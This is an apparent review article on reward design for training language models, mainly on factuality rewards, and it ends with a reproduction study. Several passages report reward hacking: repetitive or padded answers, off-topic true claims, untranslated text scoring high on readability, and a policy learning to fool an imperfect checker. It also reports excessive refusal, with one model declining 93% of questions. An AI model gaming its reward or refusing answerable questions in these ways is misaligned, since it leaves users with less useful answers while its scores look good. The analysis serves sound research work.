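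Training on one score at a time produced extreme replies. With consistency alone, a character who liked hunting answered every message with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting". Training on fluency alone led to bland replies, because these are the most predictable, and fewer than 1% of replies were consistent with any fact.

Mesgar and colleagues chose the weights by trying about 30 combinations and comparing the generated replies with human ones. In one case, raising the fluency weight from 0.15 to 0.20, with everything else unchanged, lowered the match with human replies from 20.3 to 17.6. Either the result is very sensitive to the weights or the search partly favored weights that scored well by chance.

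### Why a weight means little on its own

Consistency can add less to the reward in that system than avoiding repetition does, despite its weight of 0.4, because its score averages over all the character's facts. A reply that perfectly states one fact out of five gets only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for consistency, while a reply without repetition gets 0.22 for that. F2RL's reward has a similar problem with unequal ranges, and there too, how much each score varies between answers matters more than its range.

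If two aspects vary independently, each one's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. Suppose four answers to one prompt have factuality scores that differ little and style scores that differ a lot:

| Answer | Factuality | Style | GRPO advantage, equal weights | Scores normalized first, equal weights | Scores normalized first, factuality weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
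| A | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.78 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | +1.18 | +2 | +3 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.18 | −2 | −3 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.78 | 0 | −1 |

The standard deviation is 0.05 for factuality and 0.25 for style. With equal weights, style accounts for 96% of the variance in the total, and training pushes the policy away from the accurate answer A and toward the less accurate D. Doubling the weight on factuality doesn't reverse this, because it would have to be five times the weight on style for the two scores to have equal influence. The last two columns use scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so doubling the weight on factuality gives it twice the influence of style.

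Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general result for GRPO with large groups. They also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. With Llama, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model scored 0.99 for readability by leaving the text in simple English. A judge model preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons, but in 68.8% when the team normalized each reward separately.

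### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalization and then rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts. They argue that ordinary GRPO loses information. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO gives it twice the advantage in the second case.

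A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A small DeepSeek model was trained on mathematics with a second reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, and it scored 29.4% on a hard competition test with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, it scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit, compared with 6.5% after training with GDPO.

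Normalizing each reward separately makes GRPO even more sensitive to checker noise. When the answers are equally accurate, noise in the factuality score gets as much influence as a real difference in another aspect. The spread of scores can be small because the reward's scale is small or because there is nothing to learn from the prompt, and normalization treats both cases the same way.

### Adaptive weights

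Several newer methods recompute the balance during training. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group, on the theory that these are more informative. It multiplies each normalized score by its own standard deviation, which cancels the normalization, so in the example above it would still rank D above A. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the plain sum and changes only the divisor. Both methods therefore rank the answers to a prompt exactly as GRPO does, and any improvement has to come from how strongly they update on each prompt.

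*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and then reduces the weight of rewards close to their maximum. Its method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its range. If a length reward has reached 95% of its maximum and a correctness reward 40%, with γ at 0.75 the multiplier for correctness is about 6.4 times the one for length.

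The table compares average accuracy, in percent, across the studies:

| Study and task | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVAO, tool calls | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| DVAO, mathematics (4B model) | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 | 42.2 |
| CorrGRPO, programming (7B model) | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
| SA-MRPO, mathematics | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

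Each team's method scored best in that team's tests, and GDPO's results ranged from a modest improvement to a collapse. In the collapsed run, GDPO kept answers short and halved the model's accuracy. Separate normalization without the batch step scored 38.8 there, so separate normalization alone didn't cause the collapse. In CorrGRPO's tests on three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other. None of these comparisons used a factuality reward on long text, so they are weak evidence about which method would suit such a reward.

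Adaptive weights could also go wrong with an imperfect checker. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a fifth of true claims. A perfectly accurate policy would average 0.8, and SA-MRPO would keep weighting accuracy as if there were room for improvement, when the main thing left for the policy to learn is how to fool the checker. Too much weight on another aspect can also reduce accuracy. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests edits to an image and raises the weight on diversity when its suggestions are too alike. The designers capped that weight because setting it too high can make the model invent objects unrelated to the image.

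### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose a policy can answer a question in four ways, with these scores for factuality and completeness:

- **Cautious:** 0.90 and 0.30
- **Balanced:** 0.58 and 0.58
- **Exhaustive:** 0.30 and 0.90
- **Careless:** 0.50 and 0.50

The balanced answer is better than the careless one in both aspects. The other three answers, including the balanced one, form the Pareto front because none can be replaced with an answer that is better in one aspect without being worse in the other. The choice among them depends on which aspect matters more.

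A weighted sum never chooses the balanced answer, though. If the weights add up to 1, that answer always scores 0.58, while one of the two extremes scores at least 0.60. One reason *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives for changing the weights during training is that fixed weights provably miss parts of a front that curves inward.

The extremes win because a sum lets a gain in one aspect offset a loss in another. This also happens in Fine-Grained RLHF, where a false sentence lowers the reward by 0.5 but adds 0.6 if it has two relevant parts, for a net gain of 0.1 before the KL penalty and the completeness score.

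### Minimum levels instead of prices

A designer can instead set a minimum, for example by maximizing completeness while requiring an average factual precision of at least 0.90. The method in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximizes r₁ + λ · r₂, raising λ while the average of r₂ is below its minimum and lowering it, though never below zero, once the average is above. The objective at any moment is still a weighted sum, but the designer sets the minimum and the algorithm finds the weight. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a run with a limit on harmful output, where the weight rose at first and then fell once the model met the limit.

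Such constraints apply to average scores. A policy that gave the cautious answer two thirds of the time and the exhaustive one otherwise would average 0.50 for completeness and 0.70 for factuality. It would satisfy a minimum of 0.50 on both, but a third of its answers would have a factuality of 0.30.

A threshold on each answer prevents this. In the list above, requiring 0.50 on both aspects rules out the two extremes and leaves the balanced answer as the best. MedAgent-R1 uses such a rule when it withholds credit for correct answers with unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues tested one in mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They first cut the weight on the length reward to three quarters or a half, which had little effect because the model learned to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO,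 this change raised accuracy on the competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A target can also limit how high a reward goes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a form of PPO that keeps each reward near a target, set at the point where raising the reward further stops improving a more trusted score. If a reward exceeds its target, its multiplier can turn negative and push it back down. For a checker that is known to miss some errors, this may be safer than maximizing its score.

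### REMUL: equal in name

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines correctness with faithfulness, here meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The system, REMUL, cuts off a model's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and has three other models finish it. The reward is the number of times they reach the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

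The team also tried a "balanced" reward that added a term for correct answers. The correctness score stayed flat during training with this reward, but rose when correctness was the only reward. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.3% accuracy on four reasoning tests before training, 49.8% after training with the balanced reward and 54.0% after training with correctness alone. The balanced reward also slightly reduced how often the model's output acknowledged that a hint had changed its answer, one of the team's measures of faithfulness.

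Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict, but their formula suggests that unequal weighting may also explain the result. Three models and three cuts allow up to nine matches, while a correct answer adds only three points. Instead of rescaling the two terms, the team trained on the matches first and then fine-tuned the model on correct answers without changing the reasoning. This raised accuracy to 53.0% and the rate of acknowledging hints from 65.9% to 68.4%.

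## Long answers rewarded claim by claim

Many factual requests, such as "Who is Leon Wildes?", come with neither a source text nor a reference answer. The model writes from memory, often making 30 or more claims in one answer. Computing a reward therefore requires finding evidence to check those claims against. The reward must also favor detail, because a model can avoid nearly all errors by saying very little.

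### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues studied the problem because training models to reason seemed to make their answers less factual. On six sets of open-ended questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. They first used supervised training on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, then GRPO on 4,000 more questions, with four answers to each. For every GRPO answer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted the checkable claims and judged whether evidence from a Google search supported each one. This checker ran on 32 GPUs, as many as the training updates used.

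The reward introduced earlier is F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer earns an extra μ if a judge prefers it to a reference answer. The judge is the untrained 8B model, which writes its own answer first and then compares the two. A malformed answer gets −1.

Here is the reward for three made-up answers to the question about Wildes. The judge prefers only the long, mixed one to its own:

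| Answer | F/(T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Reward with λ = 0, μ = 0 | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe (2 of 2 claims supported) | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Long and mixed (35 of 50) | 0.69 | 3.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| True but about immigration law (40 of 40) | 0.98 | 3.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.35 |

The off-topic answer wins under every setting the team tried, and μ would have to be about 0.3 for the mixed answer to beat it. With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision, which is enough to decide between answers of similar accuracy. GRPO probably compares such answers most of the time, since all four come from the same policy. So the relevance term can stop a policy from drifting off the subject, but it would do little to correct one that had already drifted.

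Padding also works under this formula because an extra claim raises the first term, on average, whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value. If that value is 0.56, adding a claim with an 80% chance of being supported raises it on average, whether or not the claim helps the reader. The claims most likely to be supported tend to be general ones.

The team's tests of each term show this happening. The figures are averages over the six test sets, and the win rate comes from GPT-4o comparing each model's answers with those of the untrained model:

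| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
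| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding a small reward for detail to the precision reward raised both precision and detail, but the answers did worse than ever with the judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the answers contained more statements that were general and true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this and lowered precision by a few points, though the irrelevant statements returned when λ was set to 0.1.

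The paper's headline results, a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower and 23% more supported claims, both come from the run with λ at 0, which left out the detail term. The term was added out of concern that a precision reward would make answers shorter. That didn't happen here, since supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 with precision alone, but other teams did see their answers shrink. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also guarded against shorter answers in their DPO comparison by using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

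DPO did almost as well as GRPO on precision (67.8% against 68.1%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. The team attributes GRPO's advantage to both live training and the fuller reward. The fuller reward probably matters more than it seems, because the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, and GRPO trained on precision alone won only 43.5% of its comparisons.

No people checked these answers; the team cites an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human checking. VeriScore produced both the reward and the test scores, though training and testing used different models to extract and check claims. The "hallucination rate" counts every unsupported claim, including true ones that the search failed to confirm.

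### One contradiction and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues replace the count of claims with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise. They saved up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. For each new answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from those pages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the whole answer against them in one pass. This let them process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

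All-or-nothing scoring, such as Binary RAR, removes the gain from padding. If an answer has ten claims and two are false, adding ten safe claims raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9, but its Binary RAR score stays at 0.

A second advantage follows from the KL-penalized objective. The ideal policy for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

With only two possible rewards, this multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70%, and with "I don't know" 10%. If β is small, the wrong answers nearly disappear, while correct answers rise to about 67% and "I don't know" to 33%, still two to one. A graded score also changes the proportions among good answers. At β = 0.01, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies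 the odds between two answers by about 22,000, so if the checker scores one style of writing even slightly higher, that style could take over.

The reward still favours short answers, because every extra claim is another chance for a contradiction, as with RefChecker's zero-tolerance rule.

The team trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. The first two columns below give the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval rates open-ended chat, and the last column averages ten tests of general skills, including AlpacaEval:

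| Model and reward | Wrong, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| General quality judge | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
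| Graded (VeriScore) | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The larger model's long answers score only three points apart under the two factuality rewards. The rewards differ more on the short questions and in chat quality, which fell by 23% under the graded reward. However, the graded reward in this comparison appears to use precision alone, with no relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the same loss of quality with precision alone and fixed it by adding that term. The table is therefore good evidence against rewarding precision alone, but weak evidence against a graded reward that includes relevance.

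Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three designs between the two extremes. The first set a pass mark of 50% on VeriScore, the second rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicts, and the third rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three lowered chat quality. The team concludes that the reward must be binary and must judge the answer as a whole. However, a 50% pass mark allows half the claims to fail, so the tests don't show how a strict claim-by-claim rule would have done.

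#### Detail, abstention and other skills

Biographies by the larger model lost surprisingly little correct detail. They shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. It declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia set about often obscure subjects, and was right on 40% of those it answered, up from 22%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model's accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't reduced its ability to recall the facts.

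A policy that always said "I don't know" would earn a perfect score under this reward, so training relies on a KL penalty to prevent this. In a test of different KL coefficients, the policy trained at 0.001 learned to exploit the reward in a similar way, by writing answers too short to be useful. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The team used 0.003 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one.

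The experiment's design also partly explains why skills were preserved, because training stopped if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%. The graded run's AlpacaEval score fell by more than 20%, so either the rule didn't cover that run or the whole drop came between two checkpoints.

#### Other tests of the two rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with both rewards as baselines for a method of their own. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five test sets:

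| Model | Untrained | Graded | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The choice between graded and binary rewards made almost no difference here. Neither reward helped on the two models that Chen, Asai and colleagues had used, which adds to other signs that published gains in this field can be hard to reproduce. The two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other, because a combined score can hide a fall in errors if the answers also become less detailed. Luo and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which fine-tunes a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and leave the unreliable material out of the answer. That method scored 63.2 on the smallest model and 71.8 on Llama.

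A stricter all-or-nothing reward did cost detail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, so an undecided claim fails the answer too. They subtract up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for thin content, and they use no KL penalty. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, with the last column worked out from the two before it:

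| Test set | Answers with no faulty claim | Claims that are correct | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (objects and concepts) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

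The model lost a third to a half of its correct claims where it had already been fairly accurate, but none on the biographies, where it had been wrong most of the time. Some of the first column's gain on the biographies comes from refusals, which count as error-free and made up about 30% of the trained model's responses to those requests.

The penalty for thin answers was too small to discourage them. A thin answer that is certain to pass gets a reward of 0.8, so a detailed answer has a higher expected reward only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no errors. With 15 claims, each would have to be about 98.5% likely to be correct.

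The team also tried checking the claims in the model's written reasoning. This helped on tasks that supplied a document but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the checker counted tentative ideas as errors even when the model later corrected them. The team then had the model summarize its reasoning and checked the summary instead.

### KLCF: searching before training starts

A checklist of facts that a good answer should contain lets the reward directly measure what is missing. KLCF, a system from Baidu described in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, builds such checklists in advance, so training needs no live search.

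Before training, the model writes eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions. A pipeline extracts the claims in these answers and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts for each question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which estimates, without looking anything up, how likely a claim is to be true.

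During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives three factual scores:

- **Recall:** consistent items as a share of the whole checklist.
- **Precision:** consistent items as a share of those the answer addresses.
- **Truthfulness:** the truthfulness model's average score for all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist.

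The preferred weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The reward also adds 0.1 times a general-quality score from a small preference model and subtracts 1 for a malformed answer. A length penalty starts at 850 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at 2,048. The quality score replaces a KL penalty, which the designers consider unsuitable because they train directly from a base model.

Suppose an answer gets six of ten checklist items right, contradicts one and leaves out three, with an average truthfulness of 0.80. Its factual reward is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.76. A cautious answer with only two of the items, nothing contradicted and a truthfulness of 0.95 gets 0.78. With equal weights, the fuller answer would score higher, 0.75 to 0.72. These weights therefore still favor caution, and the fuller answer may need a higher quality score to earn the larger total reward.

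Changing the weights on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the results below. Recall here means the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32, capped at 1. GPT-4.1 judged the win rates against the untrained model on factuality and comprehensiveness:

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
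|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.43 | 0.68 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Without the recall score, the model becomes more accurate but much less informative, and the judge mostly prefers the untrained model. With the checklist alone, accuracy barely changes. The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness is steep from the third trained version to the fourth, which suggests that even a modest weight on recall has a large effect.

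However, a simpler reward, FActScore plus the number of claims, came close to matching KLCF. The team also used it to train a supervised fine-tuned model with GRPO. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the resulting model scored 0.610 against KLCF's 0.651 on LongWiki, 0.685 against 0.692 on LongFact, and 0.247 against 0.242 on Factory. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding detail, regardless of how the reward measures it.

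KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. Its factual scores take 2.0 seconds per answer when the steps run in parallel, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore, which made about 33 searches per answer. KLCF also needs 20 hours of preparation, but later runs can reuse the results.

The drawback of this speed is that the reward can cover only what the model has already learned. If none of the eight answers mentions a fact, it can't be on the checklist, and the model isn't penalized for leaving it out. The truthfulness model shares the weakness of RefChecker's checkers, but to a greater degree, because its memory is its only source. The first limit is deliberate, since KLCF is meant to train the model to express what it has learned and not to acquire new facts. The KLCF paper acknowledges that this could reinforce the model's mistakes.

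### Rubrics that pay for coverage

A checklist can also come from outside the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), mostly the same team behind the strict all-or-nothing reward, used this approach in a second paper, *From Refuse to Richness*. They argue that length, claim counts and a judge's overall preference can't show which information is missing, because each question calls for different content. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every training question, listing the points a rich answer should cover. A third model merged the two rubrics into one list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional.

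Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points the answer includes, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if the answer includes every required one. With ten required and five optional points, an answer that includes seven required points and all five optional ones scores 0.56, while one that includes all ten required points and two optional ones scores 0.88.

The team's preferred reward is

0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · P

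where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is coverage, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. A single unsupported sentence costs half the maximum reward, but the answer keeps its credit for coverage.

They compared five rewards. The one called "detail and preference" follows the formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but uses G in place of precision, so it is a harsher reward than the original. CL-bench tests whether a model can use unfamiliar material in its prompt, and the last column is the win rate on creative writing against a fixed model:

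| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
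| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Support, detail and preference | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Support and coverage | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

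Rewarding support alone cut coverage on both models and made them worse at tasks that have little to do with factual accuracy. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers collapsed within a few updates, so the team had to add a penalty for very short ones. When coverage alone was rewarded, Qwen's answers contained over twice as many claims, but fewer than one answer in ten was fully supported.

On DeepSeek, replacing the detail and preference terms with the rubric doubled coverage and left the share of fully supported answers unchanged. On Qwen, the same change lowered that share by five points. Only the three-part reward beat the untrained model on support, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing for both models, though some of the margins are small.

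The untrained Qwen may look better in this table than it should. On biographies written from memory, its coverage was 39%, compared with 4% to 5% for every trained version and for the untrained DeepSeek. A gap that large may reflect a difference in how the team ran the test. On the other three test sets, Qwen's coverage was 48% before training, 43% after training on support alone and 65% with the three-part reward, so the benefit of the rubric is probably larger than it appears from the averages.

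A rubric gives no credit for points that both of its writers overlooked, and it can give credit for a false statement that covers a listed point. A judge model decides whether each point is covered, and only G, one part of the three-part reward, depends on whether the sentence is supported. G is the same for an answer with one error as for an answer with many, so if a policy is likely to make at least one error, avoiding others does little to raise its reward.

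### Error rates from a commercial laboratory

Most models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest systems. OpenAI reports much lower rates for its 2026 models in internal tests. According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced as its flagship.

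Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for a cheaper model on prompts chosen to induce errors:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

The effort setting matters about as much as the model version. The older Terra at maximum effort came within six points of the newer one at low effort, so an error rate means little unless the effort setting is reported with it.

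These figures aren't comparable with the percentages in the research papers, because OpenAI's rate for Terra counts prompts, while factual precision counts claims. The difference is large for long answers. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 18% of answers with 20 claims contain at least one error. The prompts are also unusually hard by design, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

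The figures also can't show whether any of the rewards above work at this scale. Help Net Security describes the test results but not the reward OpenAI used in training, and the drop could equally come from a better base model, more reasoning or more frequent expressions of uncertainty.

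## Five factuality methods reproduced independently

In most of the work described so far, the team that designed a method also tested it, choosing the base model, test questions and judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) made the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods. They chose FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH, and the claim-by-claim reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method as its paper describes, then used each one to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No method reproduced in full, and none made the shared model substantially more factual.

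### What the five methods reward

FLAME applies DPO to pairs of the model's own answers, ranking some pairs by factual precision and others by how well they follow the instruction. FactGRPO rewards answers for being precise, detailed and preferred by a judge.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer instead of pairs. Huang and Chen label a sentence good if the evidence supports all its claims, and a whole answer good if its F1 exceeds 0.75. Recall in this F1 is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the number of claims a full answer should contain, here 100. In the published results, FactAlign raised a small Gemma model's F1 from 0.62 to 0.87. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. With 135 claims and no change in precision,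 F1 would still be about 0.87, so nearly all of the gain came from length.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models on short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Under this scoring, a model with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average by answering, so refusing earns more when p is below two thirds. The reward also includes 1 point for correct format or −1 for incorrect format, plus the share of claims in the written reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

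On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, KnowRL cut a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. Most of the improvement came from rewarding refusals. Training without the factuality term still cut wrong answers to 60.7%, while training with that term but no reward for correct answers or refusals raised them to 80.7%.

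In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also train on short questions. They sample six answers to each question and assign it one of four "knowledge states", based on whether any answer is right and whether all six mean the same thing. They describe this state in the prompt. The PPO reward is an amount between −2 and 2 that depends on the state, plus 1 if the answer is correct. As they write the formula, the state-based amount is the same for every answer to a question, so it gives the policy no reason to refuse. In a final stage, another model corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages.

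### Rebuilding the methods as published

The table compares some of the main published gains with those that Amatya and colleagues measured, all in points:

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, F1, released Llama 3 model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, F1, Gemma model trained again | +24.8 | −2.6 |
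| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on general questions | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, precision gained from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the reproduction, FLAME improved factuality by about half as much as originally reported, and it did not preserve helpfulness as the paper claimed. A judge preferred its answers to those from standard training in 37.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The loss in helpfulness began in the supervised stage, where the factual version had a win rate of 19.3% and the standard version 26.1%. The original reward models were never released and the original judge is no longer available, so the reproduction team used substitutes, which may explain part of the gap.

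The released FactAlign model gives the clearest positive result. Its answers averaged 12.0 unsupported claims instead of 14.7, and 32.4 supported claims instead of 30.5. The gain in F1 was smaller than the published one, but the two are hard to compare because answers in the original test contained over 120 claims, while answers in this one contained about 46.

The retrained Gemma model is a weaker test because the team left out the general-purpose preference data that the original training included. Huang and Chen had already reported that without this data, F1 fell slightly and the model often repeated itself. The failure therefore confirms one of their findings but doesn't test the full method.

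After training, KnowRL's released model answered two of 500 SimpleQA questions correctly, down from nine, and refused 93% of them, up from 10%. It seemed to do better than published because its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score rose only because it excludes refusals.

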